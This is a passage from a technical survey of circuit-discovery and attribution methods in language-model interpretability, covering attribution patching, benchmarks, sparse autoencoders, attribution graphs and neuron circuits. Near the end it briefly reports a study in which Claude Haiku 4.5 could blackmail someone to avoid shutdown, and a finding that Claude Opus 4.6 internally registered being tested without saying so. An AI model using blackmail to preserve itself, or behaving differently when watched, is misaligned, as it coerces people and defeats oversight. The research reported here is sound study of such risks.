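Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits that kept 1–2% of the connections and at least 85% of the model's performance. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and on many tasks more so. Circuits built from real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. They also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still reproduce the model's behaviour badly. Syed and colleagues had used overlap to argue for EAP over ACDC, so this finding weakens their case.

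### Important parts that gradients miss

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested attribution patching (AtP) on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Patching every small unit is infeasible in models this large. In Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. The researchers use AtP to rank all parts by estimated effect, then patch only the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. They can detect inflated estimates this way, but they miss important parts with estimates near zero because those parts are never patched. They found two common reasons for such misses and corrected for both in a version called AtP\*.

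One reason is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change in its query barely changes that weight, so the gradient is close to zero, as at the flat end of the sigmoid. The actual replacement may be large enough to shift the head's attention to other words. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

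The second reason is cancellation. Suppose a part raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the direct and indirect estimates cancel and the part appears to do nothing. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 2.0, which raises the average and moves the part up the ranking. But the average isn't a good estimate of the true effect of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues judged their methods by ranking and gave no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the real ones.

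Plain AtP found the most important parts with fewer runs than the other approximations they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further. To check for important parts that were still missed, they patched random subsets of the low-ranked parts. If patching these subsets has little effect, that puts a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single part in them. The limit depends on the effects of different parts roughly adding up, which Butler and colleagues' work on interactions gives some reason to doubt.

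Relevance patching replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score back from the output and divides it among the inputs to each operation by fixed rules. *RelP* (Jafari et al., 2025) compared relevance patching with attribution patching on 100 of the gift sentences in eight models. Relevance patching's scores correlated better with real patching, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had expected gradients to work poorly.

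*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to the estimate to account for changes in the slope. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether actually patching a few parts and measuring the errors in their estimates can improve the estimates for other parts. It also cautions that accurate scores for single parts do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many parts change together.

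### A common benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make the results comparable. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a given concept. Both use four tasks: the gift sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and InterpBench, a partly synthetic model whose circuit is known.

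For the circuit track, a method scores every connection, and the evaluators build circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. For each one they calculate

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing))

where M is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every connection carries its value from the contrast prompt. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 if a circuit omits parts that work against the right answer. The model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. Both averages weight sizes in proportion, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections, the only ones a person could hope to read, make up just a tenth of the range.

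*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the following scores for Llama-3.1 8B. "EAP-IG" is Hanna and colleagues' version, which blends the input embeddings.

| Task | Distance, random scores | Distance, EAP | Distance, EAP-IG | Ratio, EAP | Ratio, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift sentences | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
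| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| ARC, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

EAP-IG had a better performance ratio than EAP in all 11 pairings of task and model with reported ratios, and the best or joint best ratio of the original MIB methods in seven. Its advantage mostly disappears on the distance measure. In Llama, both methods also fit the model less well on the science questions than on the gift sentences, the task on which much of this research was developed.

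Three teams submitted circuit methods to the shared task. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the performance ratio for gift sentences in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. Another discarded connections whose scores changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. Its distances were among the lowest overall, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions its distance was 0.45, three times that of EAP-IG. A third scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well on the gift sentences in GPT-2 (a distance of 0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, since the best method depends on the measure.

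The best methods also scored close together in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), relevance patching had the lowest distance on three of the five Llama tasks and the second lowest on the other two. The new method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scored about the same as EAP and EAP-IG. BlackboxNLP invited attempts to reproduce established results for its 2026 workshop, citing evidence that popular methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

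### Finding where a model represents a concept

The benchmark's second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. In adding two-digit numbers, for instance, a model might represent whether to carry a one. That information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need to find a direction, or a few directions, that hold it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from examples:

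1. Run the model on "13 + 25", which needs no carry, and on "17 + 25", which does. Save the activation at the same place in both runs.
2. Rotate both activations into a new set of coordinates.
3. Replace a few coordinates of the first activation with those of the second, rotate back, and let the model finish the first sum.
4. If these coordinates hold the carry, the answer should be 48 instead of 38. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make 48 more likely, and repeat with many other pairs.

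The rotation lets researchers change one feature without disturbing another that shares its neurons. In the earlier two-neuron example, the French contract's activations of (0.2, 1.4) become (1, 1) in coordinates along the French and legal directions. Replacing the first coordinate with 0 and rotating back gives (−0.6, 0.8), which is the pattern for legal text alone.

MIB scores a method by how often such replacements change the output as the hypothesis predicts. Besides DAS, the benchmark includes a method that learns which units to replace from a fixed set. The units may be features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or "neurons", which here means the individual numbers in an activation. The percentages below are averages over layers:

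| Concept and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Position of the right answer, Llama-3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |

The first row comes from RAVEL, an extra dataset about cities that only this track uses. DAS beat the other original methods in 13 of 14 pairings of concept and model. SAE features did worse than neurons in all 12 pairings where both had a score, sometimes only by a point. This is disappointing because researchers train sparse autoencoders to find meaningful units. However, DAS has an advantage in this test because it learns its directions from examples of the concept being tested, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary without that information.

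In the shared task, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions during training. This raised accuracy from 75% to 84% for the concept of a city's continent in Llama. Arad and colleagues caution that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find almost any concept, including ones the model doesn't have, much as a probe can detect information that a model never uses.

### The choice of task

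All these methods require someone to choose what to explain first. They rank a model's parts by their effect on a given measure over given pairs of prompts, so they cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought to test. For DAS, someone must also propose the concept. *CircuitKIT* (2026) identifies constructing suitable prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks. It also notes that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of the methods.

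Conmy and colleagues accept that their algorithm, ACDC, automates just one step, and they defend starting from a chosen task. They argue that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one. Researchers have explained some small models on every input of the kind they were trained on, but Conmy and colleagues consider this intractable for language models at present. They suggest that software could later vary the contrast prompts and work out what each component does, neither of which ACDC does.

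Some experiments needed less preparation. Kramár and colleagues also tested AtP and AtP\* on a pair of unrelated passages, one about worries over a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Both methods were only somewhat less effective at finding the parts with the largest effects than they were with carefully matched prompts. Fast estimates may work on ordinary text, then, but unrelated passages differ in topic, grammar and much else, so a large effect doesn't show which difference a part responds to. Careful matching allowed Wang and colleagues to separate a name from its position.

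The ranking also depends on which units the researcher chose to rank. Kramár and colleagues ranked neurons, though they acknowledged growing evidence that neurons do not correspond to meaningful units. They suggest applying AtP\* to the features of sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder has far more features than its layer has neurons, but most are inactive at any moment. In some successful autoencoders for a layer of 500 neurons, only 10 to 20 features were active per token, so researchers could often patch each active feature directly instead of approximating the effect.

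## The view that learned features and attribution graphs are the route

Kramár and colleagues suggested ranking learned features instead of neurons. Some researchers think attribution should start with these features, including Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the company's own Claude models, and Samuel Marks, Can Rager and their co-authors. They consider heads and neurons the wrong units, however fast knockouts become. They first train a second network to learn a dictionary of features, then trace how those features influence one another and the model's output.

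In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) object that heads and neurons usually have several unrelated roles, so a researcher who finds an important one may still not know why it matters. Distributed alignment search needs someone to propose a concept first, which they can't do for a mechanism they don't anticipate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) accept that simple tools can often test a hypothesis, but they expect that finding the hypothesis will usually be harder, especially as models become more capable.

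### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x, such as the residual stream at one position, as a weighted sum of directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To get the values of f, the autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small open model, have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, but few are active at once.

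Training adjusts the matrix and the directions to make this quantity small, in one common version:

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours using few features, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but more error. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. They work out what a feature represents after training, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

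In the earlier two-neuron example, the French contract had activations of (0.2, 1.4). An autoencoder with a French direction and a legal direction can reconstruct these exactly by setting both features to 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But it could also learn a separate direction for French legal text, (0.14, 0.99), and set that one feature to 1.41. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the penalty would be only 1.41λ. Training can therefore favour a more specific feature than the ones the model uses.

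In October 2023, Anthropic reported using a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By May 2024 it had done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In 2025 its researchers trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features. They treated each feature and each autoencoder's error as a part of the model they could patch, and estimated its effect with integrated gradients. They kept the parts with effects above a threshold, then did the same for the connections between them. Attribution patching, which needs less compute, was also accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

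They tested the method on grammatical agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons (again meaning the individual numbers in an activation) to account for half. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000.

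This comparison overstates how well the features do. A single error term is a whole list of numbers containing everything the autoencoder missed at that point, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because the early parts respond to particular words, which differed between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it. The circuits they interpreted by hand, with 86 parts in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, reproduced only 21% of the models' performance. Those circuits did make sense, though. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect where the intervening clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form.

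The reverse test, which removes the circuit's features, avoids the problem with error terms. Removing a few features destroyed the models' performance even with every error term left in place, whereas doing the same damage with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. On the MIB benchmark, however, SAE features did worse than neurons at locating concepts that researchers had chosen in advance.

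Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the features the classifier relied on, and removing those that concerned gender made it generalise better. Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on several other practical tasks, however. In another experiment, software grouped a model's predictions into thousands of narrow behaviours, such as putting commas in dates, and found a circuit for each. Nobody had to choose those behaviours or write matched prompts, which had been the bottleneck for automated circuit discovery.

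### From autoencoders to a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. The MLP between one layer's features and the next layer's is non-linear and can combine features in complicated ways. A transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and study how its features pass information to one another.

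Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Writing xˡ for the stream at layer l, aˡ for the feature activations there and ŷˡ for the reconstructed MLP output:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = sum of (W_dec from layer k to layer l) × aᵏ, over all layers k up to l

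JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty, λ × tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × activation), summed over the features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

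Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. But the original model may amplify the concept step by step. With the separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other along the way, which the cross-layer version does not show.

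Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial predictions. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had about 235 active features per token.

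### Building an attribution graph

A match on half the prompts is too low for explaining individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects the transcoder's errors on a single prompt, and draw an attribution graph from it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record where each attention head attends and how much each rescaling step rescales. Hold these values fixed from now on.
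2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error node at each layer and position to make up the difference from the true MLP output. The local model now gives exactly the same outputs as the original on this prompt.
3. For each active feature, and for each likely next token, calculate how much every earlier feature, error node and input token contributes to it. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
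4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edge weight sums every route from the output of s to the input of t, including routes through attention heads that move information between positions. Each route is linear because attention is fixed and the MLPs are replaced. The edges into a feature therefore add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Attribution patching, by contrast, uses gradients to approximate nonlinear effects, which can introduce error.

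Suppose that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 43% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 29% |
| "Dallas" feature | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Error nodes | | | 1.2 | 17% |
| Total | | | 7.0 | 100% |

If the Dallas feature also provides half of the Texas feature's input, its indirect share is half of 43%, or about 21%, and its total share is about 33%. To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues do this calculation for all paths at once. They ignore the signs of the edges, put the shares in a matrix A, and sum A + A² + A³ + …, where each power covers paths one step longer than the last. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained.

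Attribution graphs come closer to general feature attribution than any of the other methods so far. They assign numerical shares to internal features without needing a contrast prompt or a hypothesis. But the shares are exact only for the local replacement model, and only for one token on one prompt.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

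Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph. On the longer route, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the features that promote naming a capital then activate features that promote saying "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to Austin features, which gives a shortcut.

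The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

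The researchers also tried replacing the intermediate step. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features represent which state it is, whereas suppression alone could show only that the answer depends on them. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation to change the answer, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less well.

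A researcher might have guessed roughly the Dallas result, but other graphs surprised the people who made them. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

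### How well the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

Even the successes have only coarse support. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, pushed them beyond their normal range, and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. Some agreement between the graph and the experiment is also automatic, because the intervention holds features before the chosen layer at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, but those don't always match the explanation either. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another finding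 its last digit. Suppressing features for the final 6 made Claude answer 98, as if it had combined the original size with 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues measured accuracy more systematically. They knocked out features in the original model and measured the effects on other features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged over further layers, and the replacement model's effect sizes became badly wrong. The graphs are therefore better at showing which features matter than at predicting how much they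 matter, a weakness they share with attribution patching.

Error nodes are one reason the graphs fail. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing back from the output stops at them. On one example prompt, 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. In another case, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Error nodes do make it possible to see and measure what the features miss, which larger dictionaries reduce with diminishing returns.

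Fixing the attention patterns hides more. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by attending to what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. The same would apply to the gift sentences that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend.

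Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to attention. They break down how strongly a head attends to a position into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), they applied such an analysis to 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user meant harm lowered accuracy to 48.1%. They found that features detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct answer, and that suppressing this single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), the independent researcher nuppal instead trained transcoders to replace GPT-2's attention computations as well as its MLPs.

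Graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Researchers found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one of them. This analysis therefore relied on contrast prompts, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

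### Whether the learned features are the right units

A dictionary can divide concepts more finely than an explanation needs, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, so enlarging the dictionary to reduce reconstruction error makes splitting worse. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one, which then stops activating on them. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

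Both problems make it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because the same concept may appear as different features. Ameisen and colleagues group related features into supernodes by hand, but this takes a lot of work and depends on judgement, and the automatic methods they tried weren't good enough. They see more promise in dictionaries that hold broad and narrow features together, which the Matryoshka autoencoder attempts to do.

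Dictionaries may also differ from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting points among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. For the French contract, one dictionary might divide the credit between French and legal features, while another might give all of it to a single feature for French legal text. A defender of the method could reply that both describe the same activation, and that researchers can test either by intervention. This reply works for the claim that Claude uses a representation of Texas, because that claim doesn't depend on a particular set of features. It works less well for numerical shares, which would change with the dictionary.

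The BlackboxNLP organisers' warning that even random networks can be given plausible explanations also applies to learned features. Text has patterns of its own, so a feature may respond to a recognisable topic without showing anything about what the model learned. The California experiment partly answers this concern, since a random network has no knowledge of state capitals for an intervention to redirect. But researchers have run such tests on only a tiny fraction of the millions of features in their dictionaries.

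Labels can be wrong even for real features. In the addition study, researchers could check each feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. They found that a feature they had labeled as representing any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a 6 and a 9. For a concept such as refusal, there is no complete list of cases to check.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that look alike but have different effects. Both respond to "green", promote words for green, and are active in similar layers when Claude answers that grass is green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second does not change it. Their effects differ because they connect to different downstream features. The second feeds into features for colour codes such as 00FF00, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for green's code.

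To see whether downstream connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect. They measured connections by the weight between two features, adjusted for how often the features are active together, because large weights can link features that never interact in practice. A score of 0 means Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

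| Information given about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions barely beat guessing, at least for features chosen because they look alike. Downstream connections helped, though the sample is small and even the best score is far from 0. The researchers also used these connections to study Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one of several features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on the desperation. It was also the only one that made the model use blackmail when the researchers increased it.

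### Replications and newer models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuitry for the two-step route to a state's capital in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. It also uses a dataset of state-capital questions to test software that would replace the manual work on supernodes by automatically grouping and describing the parts of a graph.

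Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks the method against a circuit that researchers had already worked out. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, and the resulting replacement model matched GPT-2 small on 59% of tokens. It made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. The graph contained sensible features, including some that respond to larger numbers in dates and prices. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. But one of the most influential features in the graph promoted the same large numbers whatever the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch may come from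 measuring one feature's effect alone, when the model uses many together. The transcoder may also have divided the computation differently from the network it imitates.

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and doubted that cross-layer transcoders would be the best way to understand models in the long run. Some of Anthropic's later work on newer models uses a different approach. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Such descriptions can reveal what a model represents,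 but they don't show how much each cause contributed to an answer. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts, and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

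## The view that ordinary neurons are good enough units

Some researchers think learned dictionaries are unnecessary because the network's own neurons are already interpretable. A dictionary only approximates the network, and whatever it misses ends up in error nodes that nobody can trace. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, and the share assigned to a neuron doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. Supporters include Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and their co-authors at Transluce and Stanford, several researchers at Goodfire, and Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic.

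Most of the field had concluded that neurons were not good enough units. Anthropic (2023) presented its early work on sparse autoencoders as a response to the problem that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows why opinions could differ, since it describes one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. Defenders of neurons reply that earlier researchers often measured them badly, either by mixing positive activations with negative ones and weak activations with strong ones, or by looking only at what makes a neuron fire and ignoring its effects.

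### Why a neuron's sign and gate matter

A neuron in GPT-2 takes one reading of the residual stream. Most newer models have gated neurons, which take two readings and multiply them. In the common SwiGLU design, with x for the stream at one position, a neuron computes:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

The neuron then adds a × w_down to the stream. Training fixes the three lists of weights, so a neuron always writes along the same line, and only the amount and the sign vary. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g acts as a gate:

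| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, the activation a is roughly g × u, which equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4. It is therefore strongly positive when the stream points along w_gate + w_up, and strongly negative when it points along w_gate − w_up. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note that these two directions are nearly at right angles, and they treat each neuron as two features, one per sign. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles. A researcher who pools texts from both poles may see two unrelated topics and call the neuron polysemantic.

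The gate can matter as well as the sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes all four combinations in the table and reports that they sometimes have quite different functions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes many neurons that "double check" for a concept. Their w_gate and w_up are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, so the neuron fires strongly only when both detect it.

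### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for grammatical agreement needed far more neurons than learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) attributes much of this gap to what earlier comparisons counted as a neuron. Those comparisons used the numbers an MLP writes to the stream, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. The non-linear function acts separately on each true neuron but not on each of these outputs, which may encourage training to give individual neurons separate jobs.

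Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. Using integrated gradients, they found that circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching closed the remaining gap with SAE features and took one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly, and knocking those neurons out removed nearly all of that preference.

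The measure in this test was the logit difference between two forms of the same verb, such as "is" and "are", so the 200 neurons don't have to explain why the model expects a verb at all. But Arora and colleagues also found small circuits without using contrast prompts, by comparing each neuron's activation with zero. This brings the method closer to general attribution, and they used it to trace individual answers:

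1. Run the model on a prompt and add up the logits of the five most likely next tokens.
2. Work backwards through a linear version of the model that gives the same output on this prompt. Hold the attention patterns, the rescaling and the SiLU factors fixed, and halve the gradient wherever two quantities multiply, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.
3. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient, and keep the neurons whose scores are at least 0.5% of the total.
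4. Score the connections between these neurons, blocking routes through other MLPs so that only direct influence counts.
5. Look up a description of each neuron that a language model has written, and group related neurons by hand.

This method can't explain why a head attended where it did, because step 2 fixes the attention patterns. The original attribution graphs have the same limitation.

Arora and colleagues applied the method to 50 questions about state capitals like the Dallas example. On the Dallas question, it kept 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's answer for five of the six groups, all except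 the group for the word "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name other states' capitals.

The researchers knew which groups to expect when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match with Claude less striking. The interventions are stronger evidence. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions, so the neuron has a consistent role beyond the prompt about Dallas. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

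### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons and found that many of the features were copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, these copies typically account for about half of all feature activity in late layers.

These copies were also the most reproducible features. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Enlarging the dictionaries to a million features raised the number that reappeared to only about 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

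They also built a replacement model from the neurons, keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. But the predictions were poor without an additional matrix trained to correct the output.

Transcoders still did better on fine detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. The same was true of the best neuron for almost none of them. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, while the transcoder had a clean feature for red that combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combined features.

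### Rereading the classic polysemantic neurons

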